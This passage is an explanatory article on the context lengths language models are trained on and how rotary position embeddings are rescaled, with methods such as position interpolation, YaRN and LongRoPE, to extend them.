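# The context length language models are trained on, and how far rotary position embeddings can stretch it

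## What context length means and how rotary embeddings encode position

The context length of a language model is the amount of text it can use to predict the next word, measured in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Several models now accept a million tokens, but developers still do most of the training on far shorter sequences and lengthen the context in a later stage. In most open models, that stage depends on the rotary position embedding (RoPE), the model's method of representing word order, and in particular on a constant in it called the base.

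### Attention and its cost

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and nearly all current language models descend from it. Its central operation, attention, lets each token draw information from other tokens. For every token, the model computes three vectors, or lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To decide how much token A should draw on token B, the model takes the dot product of A's query and B's key, meaning it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides this by the square root of the number of entries in each vector to get the attention score. The softmax function then turns all of A's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and A's output is the weighted average of the value vectors. Each layer runs many of these operations in parallel, in units called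 heads. When the model generates text, a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it.

With n tokens there are about n²/2 such pairs, so doubling the text quadruples the number of scores. Going from 4,096 tokens to 131,072 (usually written 128K, where K is 1,024) makes the text 32 times longer and the number of scores 1,024 times larger. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) splits a layer's computation into comparing tokens, which grows with n², and producing the queries, keys and values, which grows only with n. Constants aside, the two are equal when n matches the width of the model, the number of entries in the vector it keeps for each token. In a model 4,096 numbers wide, the quadratic term is a minor part of the computation at 1,000 tokens and by far the larger part at 100,000.

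Better software has removed much of the memory burden of attention, but the arithmetic is harder to avoid. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves that no algorithm can compute exact softmax attention substantially faster than quadratic time if the strong exponential time hypothesis holds. Under this widely used conjecture, no method for solving general logic puzzles does much better than trying every assignment. Faster variants of attention exist, but they change the calculation, for instance by skipping most pairs of tokens. For a developer with a fixed budget, the obvious way to save computation is to train on short sequences.

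### Four different lengths

"Context length" can mean any of four numbers. Native training length is the sequence length that developers use for most of pretraining. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists it as 4,096 tokens for Meta's open model Llama 2 and 8,192 for its successor, Llama 3. Extended length is the longest sequence length in the later training stages that lengthen the context. The context window is the longest input that the developer says the released model accepts, and it need not match any length used in training. Effective length is the input length up to which the model passes a given test, so it changes with the test.

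A model's stated context window can be much longer than the length it was trained on or the length it can use effectively. Qwen2 72B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, was trained on up to 32K tokens and had a stated window of 128K. Its effective length was 32K on RULER, a benchmark that Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) built to check such claims.

### How RoPE encodes position

Attention on its own takes almost no account of token order. The dot product of a query and a key depends on the two vectors, not on the tokens' positions, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same scores between the same words. Vaswani and colleagues encoded position by adding a pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector, with a different pattern for each position. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the addition with a rotation.

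Rotary embeddings are designed so that the score between a query at position m and a key at position n depends only on the content of the two tokens and the distance m − n. In two dimensions, rotation achieves this. If the query and key are arrows on a plane, the embedding rotates the query by m·θ and the key by n·θ, where θ is a fixed angle. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Rotation preserves the lengths and changes the angle from φ to φ + (m − n)θ, so the positions affect the score only through their difference. For example, if θ is one radian (about 57 degrees), a query at position 10 and a key at position 7 rotate by 3 radians relative to each other. Moving both a thousand tokens along leaves this relative rotation unchanged.

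Real queries and keys have more than two entries, and RoPE handles them two at a time:

1. Split the vector of d numbers into d/2 pairs, and number the pairs i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1.
2. Assign pair i the speed θᵢ = base^(−2i/d), in radians per token. Su and colleagues set the base to 10,000.
3. For a token at position m, rotate pair i of its query and of its key by m·θᵢ. Leave the value vector alone.
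4. Take the dot product as before.

Each pair then contributes its own cosine, and the score, before the division by √d, is

Σᵢ |qᵢ| |kᵢ| cos(φᵢ + (m − n)θᵢ)

where |qᵢ| and |kᵢ| are the lengths of the i-th pair in the query and the key, and φᵢ is the angle between them before rotation. The content of the tokens fixes the lengths and the starting angles. Distance does the rest.

Rotation leaves the length of a vector unchanged, so a late position cannot make a token's query or key larger. The method also adds no parameters for the model to learn. Su and colleagues proved that an upper bound on the score shrinks as two tokens move apart, which fits the intuition that distant words usually matter less, although the score itself need not shrink. EleutherAI, an open research group that adopted the method early, reported in its blog post *rotary embeddings* that models of up to about 1.4 billion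 parameters had lower prediction error with the method than with learned position vectors, for 1 to 3% more running time.

### A worked example

A head in Llama 2 has d = 128 dimensions, which form 64 pairs. With the original base of 10,000, pair 0 has a speed of 10,000⁰ = 1 radian per token. A pair's wavelength is the number of tokens it takes to complete a full turn, which is 2π divided by its speed, or 2π × 10,000^(2i/128) for pair i. The wavelength is about 6.3 tokens for pair 0 and about 54,400 tokens for pair 63, the slowest.

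| Pair | Wavelength (tokens) | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Turns in 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 652 | 5,215 |
| 16 | 63 | 65 | 522 |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 | 52 |
| 45 | 4,080 | 1.004 | 8.0 |
| 46 | 4,712 | 0.87 | 7.0 |
| 55 | 17,200 | 0.24 | 1.9 |
| 63 | 54,400 | 0.075 | 0.60 |

The pairs turn at different speeds, somewhat like the hands of a clock. A one-token step turns pair 0 by 57 degrees and pair 63 by less than a hundredth of a degree, so only the fast pairs can separate neighbouring tokens. But pair 0 returns almost to its starting angle after six tokens, so the slow pairs are needed to distinguish a distance of 6 from one of 6,000. According to *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026), fast rotations summed over many pairs act like noise on the score at long range, whereas slow ones are steady but nearly useless for telling adjacent positions apart.

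Some papers, including *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (Liu, 2026), shorten the formula for the longest wavelength to 2π × base, which would give 62,800 tokens here. The exact exponent on the base is (d − 2)/d rather than 1, so the shortened formula overestimates the wavelength by about 15%.

### Angles that training never showed

Suppose developers train this model on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Pairs 0 to 45 complete at least one turn within that length, though pair 45 only barely does, and the other 18 pairs do not. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports the same split for Llama 2, counting single entries rather than pairs. The first 92 of the 128 entries pass through a full cycle in training, and the last 36 do not.

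Pair 63, the slowest, rotates only 27 degrees, or 7.5% of a turn, over 4,096 tokens, and its cosine (taking φ as zero) falls from 1 to 0.89. The model has no chance to learn how to use the pair's other angles. Over 32,768 tokens, the same pair rotates 217 degrees. Its cosine reaches −1 for tokens about 27,200 apart, so a pair that always added to the score of a well-matched query and key in training now subtracts from it. Rotation angles that occur at long range but never occurred in training are called out-of-distribution angles. Nine of the 64 pairs, numbers 55 to 63, rotate less than a quarter turn in training, so their cosines never fall below zero there.

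Fast pairs don't have this problem. At a distance of 20,000 tokens, pair 10 is at an angle it has already passed through hundreds of times or more. To check whether the slow pairs cause the damage, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with several larger bases and plotted the two groups' contributions to the attention score separately. The contribution from the first 92 entries stayed fairly stable at every distance, while the contribution from the last 36 varied widely. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose once the input passed the length at which, by their account, those last 36 entries reach unfamiliar angles. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from one family of models, and *Position Encoding in Transformers*, a 2026 survey, warns against treating the resulting formula as a hard limit that holds across models.

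Raising the base slows every pair except pair 0. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000, which stretches the slowest wavelength to about 2.6 million tokens. Over 4,096 tokens, 32 of the 64 pairs complete a turn at this base, compared with 46 at base 10,000. The slowest pair turns less than 5 degrees in 32,768 tokens, well within the 27 degrees it covers in 4,096 tokens at base 10,000. This is why changing the base or rescaling positions can help a model that has already trained at the shorter length. If a model trains at the higher base from the start, its slow pairs still rotate to angles not seen in training as soon as the input is longer than the training sequences.

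### Tests of long context

Perplexity is the oldest measure of whether a model can handle long text. It is calculated from the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. In EleutherAI's comparison, a loss of 2.759 corresponds to a perplexity of 15.78, so the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens.

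A model can have low perplexity without using distant text, because most words are predictable from the sentence or page around them. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a fact 50,000 tokens back, and that a model that doesn't use the fact gives that token a probability of 0.001, while one that does gives it 0.9. Not using the fact raises the average loss by about 0.007 and perplexity by 0.7%, too little to see on most plots. Men and colleagues found a real case when they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with a base of only 500, at which even the slowest pair completes a turn in about 2,900 tokens and no angle is out of distribution. Perplexity stayed low up to 128K tokens, but the model failed to retrieve information from inputs as short as 1K, so avoiding unfamiliar angles is evidently not enough to ensure retrieval.

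Retrieval tests directly measure whether a model can find information in distant text. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the examiner hides one fact, such as a "magic number", in a long stretch of irrelevant text and asks the model for it. In *How Long Can Context Length of Open-Source LLMs truly Promise?*, Li, Shao and colleagues introduced Long-eval, a harder test. In the version that Men and colleagues used, the input consists of many similar random sentences and the question is about one of them, so the target does not stand out.

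RULER combines 13 synthetic tasks at lengths from 4K to 128K. Some are harder needle tests, with several needles or with decoys. Others ask the model to follow a chain of variable assignments, to find the most common words in a list, or to answer questions amid distracting paragraphs. Hsieh and colleagues define effective length as the longest input at which a model's average score exceeds 85.6%, the score of Llama 2 7B at 4K. Four of their 2024 results:

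| Model | Longest training length | Context window | Effective length | Score at 4K | Score at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 128K | 64K | 96.5% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2 72B | 32K | 128K | 32K | 96.9% | 53.7% |
| GradientAI Llama 3 70B | 1M | 1M | 16K | 95.1% | 72.1% |
| LWM 7B | 1M | 1M | below 4K | 82.3% | 65.0% |

A single cut-off makes these figures easy to compare, but also easy to over-interpret. GradientAI's model has an effective length of 16K because it scored 85.4% at 32K, 0.2 points below the cut-off, yet it beats Llama 3.1 70B at 128K. LWM's score drops the least of the four between 4K and 128K, but it is below the cut-off at every length because LWM is a weaker model to begin with. Effective length in this sense therefore reflects both general ability and tolerance for long input.

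HELMET, a benchmark by Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), is closer to ordinary use. It covers seven kinds of task at up to 128K tokens, including summarising novels and legal documents, answering questions from retrieved passages, and learning a classification scheme from many examples. Yen and colleagues tested 59 models and found that most had perfect needle-in-a-haystack scores, but that such synthetic tests did not reliably predict performance on the other tasks.

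## How training lengths grew from 2,048 tokens to million-token final stages

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on sequences of 2,048 tokens, which was also the longest input the finished model accepted. Training length and context window were also equal in Meta's Llama models through April 2024, growing from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192. Meta departed from this pattern three months later with Llama 3.1, still doing most of the training at 8,192 tokens but adding a later stage that ran up to 128K.

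| Model | Released | Native training length | Extended length | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 2,048 | none | 2,048 |
| Llama 1 | Feb 2023 | 2,048 | none | 2,048 |
| Llama 2 | Jul 2023 | 4,096 | none | 4,096 |
| Llama 3 | Apr 2024 | 8,192 | none | 8,192 |
| Llama 3.1 | Jul 2024 | 8,192 | 128K | 128K |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 4K | 128K | 128K |
| Qwen3 | Apr 2025 | 4,096 | 32K | 128K |
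| Olmo 3 | Nov 2025 | 8,192 | 64K | 64K |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | starts at 4K, probably 64K or more for most of training | 1M | 1M |
| Mellum 2 | May 2026 | 8,192 | 128K | 128K |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | starts at 8K | 1M | 1M |
| K2-Horizon | Nov 2026 | 8K | 512K | 512K |

Native training length rose fourfold in the four years between GPT-3 and Llama 3, or about 1.4-fold a year, and in most of these models it has not risen since. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev et al., 2026) gives 8,192 tokens for a coding model from the software company JetBrains. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, gives 8K, a sixty-fourth of the final window. Qwen3 is the only model in the table whose window exceeds its longest training length. Alibaba trained it at up to 32K and uses YaRN, a method of rescaling RoPE, to reach 128K when the model is in use.

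Unlike the other models in this section, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has no position encoding. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, gives its context window as one million tokens. Rots's reimplementation of *Kimi K3* (2026), an independent project based on that report, follows a four-stage schedule of 8K, 64K, 256K and 1M tokens. In 69 of the model's 93 layers, a running summary of the text replaces ordinary attention, and older content fades from the summary as new tokens arrive. The model gets information about word order only from this fading. Moonshot therefore has no rotation angles to rescale when it lengthens the context, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out.

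OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advertise the context windows of their current models but mostly do not publish the lengths those models were trained on. The pattern in the table therefore comes from open models, plus GPT-3, which is closed.

### DeepSeek-V4's schedule

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, Flash with 284 billion parameters and Pro with 1.6 trillion. For both, DeepSeek started training at 4K tokens and moved to 16K, 64K and finally 1M. Flash's training went as follows:

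1. For the first trillion tokens, DeepSeek used dense attention, without selecting among earlier tokens. The sequence length started at 4K.
2. At a length of 64K, DeepSeek switched to sparse attention, in which each token attends to a selection of the earlier text. A short warm-up trained the component that makes the selection.
3. Sparse attention stayed on for the rest of the 32 trillion tokens, while the length went up to 1M.
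4. Near the end, the learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the model, fell to a tenth of its peak.

For most of the run, each update used 75.5 million tokens, enough for 18,432 sequences of 4K tokens or 72 sequences of 1M.

DeepSeek does not report how many tokens it used at each length, but the training schedule allows a rough estimate for Flash. If sparse attention began right after the first trillion tokens, the 4K and 16K stages together used at most one trillion of the 32 trillion. The other 31 trillion or so would then have been in sequences of 64K or longer, which would make Flash's native training length at least eight times Llama 3's. This is an inference from two sentences on the training setup, and DeepSeek doesn't say how the 31 trillion were divided between 64K and 1M. The inference is weaker for Pro, which had a longer dense stage of unstated length.

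Long training sequences can also be made up of short documents. DeepSeek packs several documents into each sequence and, unlike in DeepSeek-V3, blocks attention between them. A token in a 3,000-token web page never attends more than 3,000 tokens back, even if the page is part of a 64K sequence. So only long documents turn RoPE's slow pairs to new angles. A model trained on trillions of tokens in 64K sequences could still have little practice attending across 50,000 tokens if few of the documents are that long.

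*DeepSeek-V4* describes the models' support for 1M tokens as native, but the Pro model's published configuration uses YaRN to extend an original length of 64K by a factor of 16, to 1M. "Native" can therefore only mean that DeepSeek extended the context and trained the model at 1M before release, so that users do not have to extend it themselves. The configuration is also consistent with the inference that 64K was the main training length.

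Other developers disclose more about how many tokens the long stages take. JetBrains trained Mellum 2 on about 10.65 trillion tokens at a length of 8,192 and then about 117 billion at 131,072, so the long stage was 1.1% of the total. Solar Open 2, a July 2026 model with a 1M window, extended its context during the last 0.9 trillion of about 12 trillion tokens, according to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), though that stage also introduced reasoning and agent data.

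K2-Horizon had a "mid-training" phase of roughly 1.9 trillion tokens after its main run at 8K. About 1.1 trillion of these were at 32K, and the rest were at 128K and 512K. The RoPE base rose from 500,000 at 8K to 1 million at 32K and 10 million from 128K onward. *K2-Horizon* also describes a run that used 40K instead of 32K in its first stage because the model had a smaller vocabulary, which splits the same text into more tokens. Documents prepared for a 32K context would not have fitted. Lengths in tokens are therefore only roughly comparable between models.

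### How fast context windows have grown

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the longest context windows have grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 10-fold to 50-fold. From 123 models, it kept those whose windows were among the ten longest at release, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length over time. At face value, windows grew about twenty times as fast per year as native training length did between GPT-3 and Llama 3.

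The ten-longest rule probably makes the trend steeper. The data include few models from 2023, so nearly all the early ones qualify, even Llama 2 with a 4K window, which came out a week after Anthropic's Claude 2 with 100K. The record alone rose from 100K with Claude 2 in July 2023 to 10 million with Meta's Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, or about 14-fold a year. Without Scout, the longest window in the data is 2 million, from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, and the record's growth from July 2023 to the end of the data in June 2025 drops to just under fivefold a year.

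Scout's stated window is also the least representative of training, since Meta trained the model at 256K, a fortieth of that length. DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Solar Open 2, all from 2026, stop at 1M. If windows had kept growing 30-fold a year from 1M in spring 2025, they would have reached about 300 million tokens by December 2026, and the large open models are far below that.

For effective length, Epoch AI estimated the input length at which each model's accuracy falls to 80% on two benchmarks. Fiction.liveBench tests comprehension of stories, and MRCR tests whether a model can retrieve the right passage from a long conversation that contains similar ones. The best result rose more than 250-fold in the nine months to June 2025. A few entries show how little the stated window predicts:

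| Model | Context window | Length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 10M | 464 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1M | 2,434 |
| o3 (medium effort) | 200K | 125,941 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 1M | 876,930 |

The last figure depends on extrapolation, since Fiction.liveBench stops at 192K tokens. It also uses the easiest of three MRCR settings, with a single distractor passage. With seven distractors, the same Gemini model exceeds 80% only on 8K inputs. The measure is also noisy, as two entries for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled experimental and preview, differ ninefold. Epoch AI's interval for the growth of effective length runs from 200-fold to 20,000-fold a year, so the data support rapid improvement on these two tests but not a particular rate.

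### Why most training uses short sequences

The obvious reason is the computation attention requires. In a model shaped like Llama 2 7B, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, processing one token takes about 14 billion operations regardless of sequence length, or roughly two per parameter. Attention adds about 262,000 operations per token for each token of sequence length, assuming each token attends to half the sequence on average.

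| Sequence length | Attention operations per token | Total cost per token, relative to 4K |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.1 billion | 1 |
| 8,192 | 2.1 billion | 1.07 |
| 65,536 | 17 billion | 2.1 |
| 131,072 | 34 billion | 3.2 |
| 1,048,576 | 275 billion | 19 |

Moving from 4K to 8K increases the arithmetic by only about 7%. Training entirely at 128K would triple it, and training at 1M would multiply it by 19. Training can slow down by more than these operation counts imply, because the intermediate results for one long sequence may not fit on a single chip. Developers then split the sequence across several chips, which have to exchange data.

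Newer designs reduce the computation and memory that long contexts require. Mellum 2 limits three of every four layers to the most recent 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek-V4 merges the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens, in groups of 4 in some layers and 128 in others. In the layers that merge groups of 4, each token attends to only 512 selected entries in Flash and 1,024 in Pro. With a 1M context, Pro needs 27% of the computation per generated token that the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 needs, and 10% of the memory for stored keys and values. These savings probably explain how DeepSeek could do so much of its training at 64K or beyond.

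Blocking attention between documents also reduces compute, because the model can skip every pair of tokens that belong to different documents. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss open model whose context grew from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens in four steps. The paper reports that blocking attention this way let training at 131,072 tokens use about as much compute as training at 65,536 had for the previous version. The saving is largest when the documents are short, which is also when the model learns least about long-range relationships from the long sequence.

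Long documents are scarce, so developers search for them or make their own. The Apertus team could not fill its per-step image budget with real documents of the right length at 32K, 65K or 131K, though it could at 262K. DeepSeek made a particular effort to collect scientific papers and technical reports. For Mellum 2, JetBrains joined related files from the same code repository so that the model had to use one file to complete another. The Chinese journalist Xu Youyang reports in *Beyond One Million Tokens, Kimi K3 Starts Learning to "Pause"* (2026) that Moonshot wrote synthetic tasks at the million-token scale for Kimi K3.

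Adding more long text does not always improve a model. When JetBrains trained Mellum 2, long reasoning traces dominated the longest part of its data and pushed the model towards reasoning-style output, so JetBrains had to cut them back. Adding Longmino, the Allen Institute for AI's long-document collection for Olmo 3, lowered Mellum 2's scores on the RULER benchmark by 2 to 3 points at every length.

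A short final stage also seems to achieve most of the gains of a longer one. Kojic and colleagues found that after 30 billion tokens at 128K, Mellum 2's RULER scores were within about a point of their level after 117 billion. JetBrains continued training mainly because the model's router, which assigns tokens to specialised sub-networks, was still adjusting to the longer sequences. A formatting error lowered the scores throughout this stage, but it should affect the comparison between them less.

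### Whether native training length matters

If a stage of 30 billion tokens can take a model from 8K to 128K, the length of the earlier training might hardly matter. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, tested this as part of a larger experiment. They trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, called OlmPool, each on 140 billion tokens. They then raised the RoPE base and trained each model on 10 billion more tokens at 64K. The data, their order, the tokenizer and the learning-rate schedule were the same throughout, and the models differed mainly in four choices:

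- **Native training length:** 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.
- **Sliding windows:** whether three of every four layers see only the most recent 4,096 tokens.
- **Grouped-query attention:** whether several attention heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model runs.
- **QK norm:** whether the model rescales its queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them, which makes training more stable.

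Every option had already been used in the Llama, Qwen or Olmo families. On HELMET at 32K, the final models scored between 29.9 and 56.4 out of 100.

Pretraining at 4K instead of 8K cost 1 to 2 points on average. That is close to the noise, because the random numbers that initialise a model moved long-context scores by an average of 7.7% of the full range, or about 2 points on this scale, and by up to 17%. Two pairs of models allow a cleaner comparison, since they share an initialisation and differ only in native length:

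| Architecture | Native length | HELMET 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-like | 4K | 58.5 | 55.2 | 50.2 | 42.1 |
| Llama 3-like | 8K | 57.8 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 48.4 |
| Olmo-like, without sliding windows | 4K | 54.3 | 52.3 | 47.4 | 37.6 |
| Olmo-like, without sliding windows | 8K | 57.7 | 54.3 | 48.7 | 39.7 |

In the Llama-like pair, the model pretrained at 4K is slightly ahead on inputs of 8K and 16K but 6.3 points behind at 64K. The average at 32K may therefore understate how much short pretraining hurts performance near the end of the extended range. But the gap doesn't widen in the same way in the Olmo-like pair, and two pairs are too few to tell whether the pattern is general.

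Architecture made a much larger difference. Removing QK norm from the Olmo 3 design and moving its normalisation to before each layer's operations together raised the score by 6 points. Sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention and by an average of 9 points in models with it. The worst model, with a native length of 8K, combined sliding windows, grouped-query attention and a variant of QK norm. The Llama-like model pretrained at 4K scored 20 points higher and beat 15 of the 20 models pretrained at 8K.

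The number of unfavourable choices a model contains, out of the four, explains 67% of the variation in scores. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that each one limits how precisely the model can direct its attention. Sliding windows and short pretraining may cause some of the same harm, since a 4K window confines some layers to nearby text and 4K pretraining confines all of them.

Developers could easily miss these differences before the long stage, because loss at the end of pretraining explained only 29% of the variation in later HELMET scores, and a set of 16 standard short benchmarks explained 17%. Longer extension training did not close the gap in a comparison of three architectures, where the worst scored lower after 50 billion tokens than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion. The ranking of two architectures also held when Bertsch and colleagues pretrained them for up to 2 trillion tokens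 before extending them.

OlmPool compares only native lengths of 4K and 8K, and trains its models no further than 64K. It gives good reason to think a developer planning a 64K model should prioritize architecture over native length, but it can't show whether pretraining mostly at 64K, as DeepSeek appears to have done, makes a model better at 1M.

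## How a trained model is stretched: position interpolation, YaRN and LongRoPE

Suppose a developer wants to extend a model trained at 4,096 tokens to 32,768, a scale factor (s) of 8. Like Llama 2 7B, the model has heads of 128 entries and a base of 10,000, so 18 of its 64 pairs would reach unfamiliar angles. The simplest plan is to leave the embedding alone and train on longer text. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this plan on the first LLaMA model, which was trained at 2,048 tokens. After 10,000 updates, the model could find a hidden five-digit number only up to 2,560 tokens back. Changing the rotation speeds before the extra training works far better.

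### Position interpolation

Chen and colleagues' own method divides every position by s before rotating. In the running example, token 20,000 gets the rotation that position 2,500 had in training. Every pair turns at an eighth of its old speed, so the slowest now takes 32,768 tokens to cover 27 degrees instead of 4,096, and no pair reaches a new angle.

Positions now fall between whole numbers, and the model never saw fractional positions in training either. But the attention score is a sum of smooth waves, so it can't change abruptly between neighbouring positions. Chen and colleagues proved that, between two whole-number distances, the score in a 128-entry head differs from a straight line joining its values there by at most 0.43 times the largest |qᵢ||kᵢ|. This limit is about 600 times smaller than the one they could prove for distances beyond the training length. Both limits are worst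 cases, so actual scores may differ by much less than a factor of 600.

Position interpolation weakens the signal for local word order. At an eightfold stretch, the angle between neighbouring tokens in the fastest pair falls from 1 radian to 0.125, or about 7 degrees. When Chen and colleagues stretched LLaMA 7B by this much, its perplexity on books was 112 before any further training, then fell to 7.05 after 200 updates and 6.83 after 1,000. Both are better than the original model's 7.20 at 2,048 tokens. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, dropped from 76.1% to 69.8%, and to 64.7% when they doubled s to 16. They suggest that BoolQ depends on close attention to word order. Scores on their other short tasks fell less.

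Together.ai stretched Llama 2 7B from 4K to 32K in this way, the same extension as in the running example. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) reports that this model found a number hidden in the text every time at lengths up to 32K. It scored 47.6 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 53.1 for the original model, while its score on the general knowledge test MMLU barely changed.

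### Raising the base

A less damaging approach is to slow mainly the slow pairs. In 2023 a Reddit user called bloc97 posted a way to do this by changing only the base, multiplying it by s^(d/(d−2)). Here the new base is 10,000 × 8^(128/126), or about 82,700. Pair i then rotates 8^(i/63) times slower, so the fastest pair (i = 0) is unchanged and the slowest (i = 63) is exactly eight times slower. The method is known as NTK-aware scaling, after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of what neural networks learn easily. The theory predicts that networks have trouble learning fine detail from inputs that vary only slowly, and position interpolation makes all the inputs vary more slowly.

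The formula doesn't slow pairs 46 to 62 enough to keep them within the range of angles they covered in training. Pair 55, for example, slows by a factor of 6.1 rather than 8, so it reaches 112 degrees over 32,768 tokens, although it never passed 86 degrees in training. Keeping all of these pairs within their old range would require a base of about 180,000. Peng and colleagues note that users therefore have to set s higher than the extension they want, and usually have to find the best base by trial and error.

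Many developers skip the NTK-aware formula, choose a much larger base and continue training. Xiong and colleagues at Meta published this method in 2023. They raised the base mainly to weaken RoPE's tendency to favour nearby tokens, not to avoid unfamiliar angles. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes raising the base from 50,000 to 1 million to extend the context from 4K to 32K tokens. This is a 20-fold increase, compared with the 8.3-fold increase the formula gives. The 32K stage took about 9% of training steps and ran 40% slower than training at 4K. Half of its data was still shorter than 4,096 tokens.

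Peng and colleagues put the training time of Xiong's 7B model at 64,000 GPU-hours, compared with 384 for their own 128K model. Changing the rotation speeds adds no computation, so the gap comes from how much training each group did. If the base is high enough, the training sequences can be shorter than the target length. Meta trained Code Llama, a programming model, on 16K sequences with a base of 1 million, and the 7B version still found hidden numbers 94% of the time at lengths up to 112K. Men and colleagues argue that any given length also requires a minimum base, and their argument doesn't depend on unfamiliar angles.

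### YaRN

YaRN treats each pair according to r, the number of turns it completes within the native training length. Pairs that complete many turns keep their speed, pairs that never complete one slow down by s, and the rest get a mixture. A ramp function γ sets the proportions:

- γ(r) = 0 if r < α
- γ(r) = 1 if r > β
- γ(r) = (r − α)/(β − α) otherwise
- new speed = (1 − γ)·θ/s + γ·θ

Peng and colleagues found by experiment that α = 1 and β = 32 suit the Llama family. In the running example, pairs 0 to 20 then keep their speeds, pairs 46 to 63 slow by a factor of 8, and the 25 pairs in between get a blend. The factors by which three methods slow selected pairs are:

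| Pair | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 652 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 65 | 8 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 32 | 6.5 | 8 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 46 | 0.87 | 8 | 4.6 | 8 |
| 55 | 0.24 | 8 | 6.1 | 8 |
| 63 | 0.075 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The second part of YaRN sharpens attention. With eight times as many tokens competing in the softmax, the weight on any one of them tends to shrink. YaRN divides every attention score by a temperature t, where

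√(1/t) = 0.1 ln(s) + 1

For s = 8 the right-hand side is 1.208, so scores grow by a factor of 1.208², or 1.46. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 points above all the others, which are tied. It gets 3.5% of the attention weight among 4,096 tokens but only 0.45% among 32,768, and multiplying the scores by 1.46 raises its share to 4.3%. Peng and colleagues fitted the formula to perplexity measurements on LLaMA models rather than deriving it from theory. *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that models make more retrieval errors when their attention is widely spread, which independently supports increasing the scores.

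Peng and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMA 7B, using ten long mathematical documents. "NTK-by-parts" is YaRN without the temperature. The unmodified model's perplexity at 2K tokens was 4.05.

| Method | s = 8, no training: 2K | 8K | 16K | s = 16, 400 updates: 2K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | >10 | >10 | >10 | 5.70 | 3.97 | 3.57 |
| NTK-aware | 4.64 | 4.24 | >10 | 4.39 | 3.21 | 8.49 |
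| NTK-by-parts | 4.98 | 5.33 | 5.79 | 4.14 | 3.12 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 4.37 | 3.81 | 3.33 | 4.19 | 3.09 | 2.77 |

The temperature makes a large difference before training and almost none after it, presumably because training itself sharpens the model's attention. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to position interpolation, because the table partly measures how fast a model adapts. After 400 updates, position interpolation's perplexity at 2K is 41% above the original model's, but Chen and colleagues saw a rise of only 2% at the same s after about five times as much training.

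Peng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 64K sequences for 400 updates with s = 16, then 200 more with s = 32. The final model found hidden numbers 99.4% of the time at lengths up to 128K, twice the length of those training sequences. It scored 41.7 on MMLU, down from 43.8 for the original model.

A fixed scaling factor s makes the model perform worse even on short prompts. Dynamic scaling avoids this by keeping s at 1 until the input passes the native training length, then recomputing it as the text grows. Models normally store the keys of earlier tokens for reuse, but every stored key needs a new rotation when s changes, so the software has to store keys unrotated.

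### LongRoPE and its successor

YaRN's three groups and their boundaries are human choices. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongRoPE*, searched for a separate factor for each pair instead. For s = 8, their search allows any factor from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.01, which gives about 10¹⁹⁰ combinations for 64 pairs. They used an evolutionary search:

1. Start with 64 sets of factors, consisting of those from position interpolation, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN, plus random variations on them.
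2. Run the model with each set on five long books and record the perplexity.
3. Keep the best 32 sets, and make 32 new ones by altering or combining them.
4. Repeat 40 times and take the best set.

A slower pair's factor must be at least as large as a faster pair's, which rules out most combinations. The search also chooses how many tokens at the start of the text, up to 256, keep their original rotation, because models attend heavily to the first few tokens.

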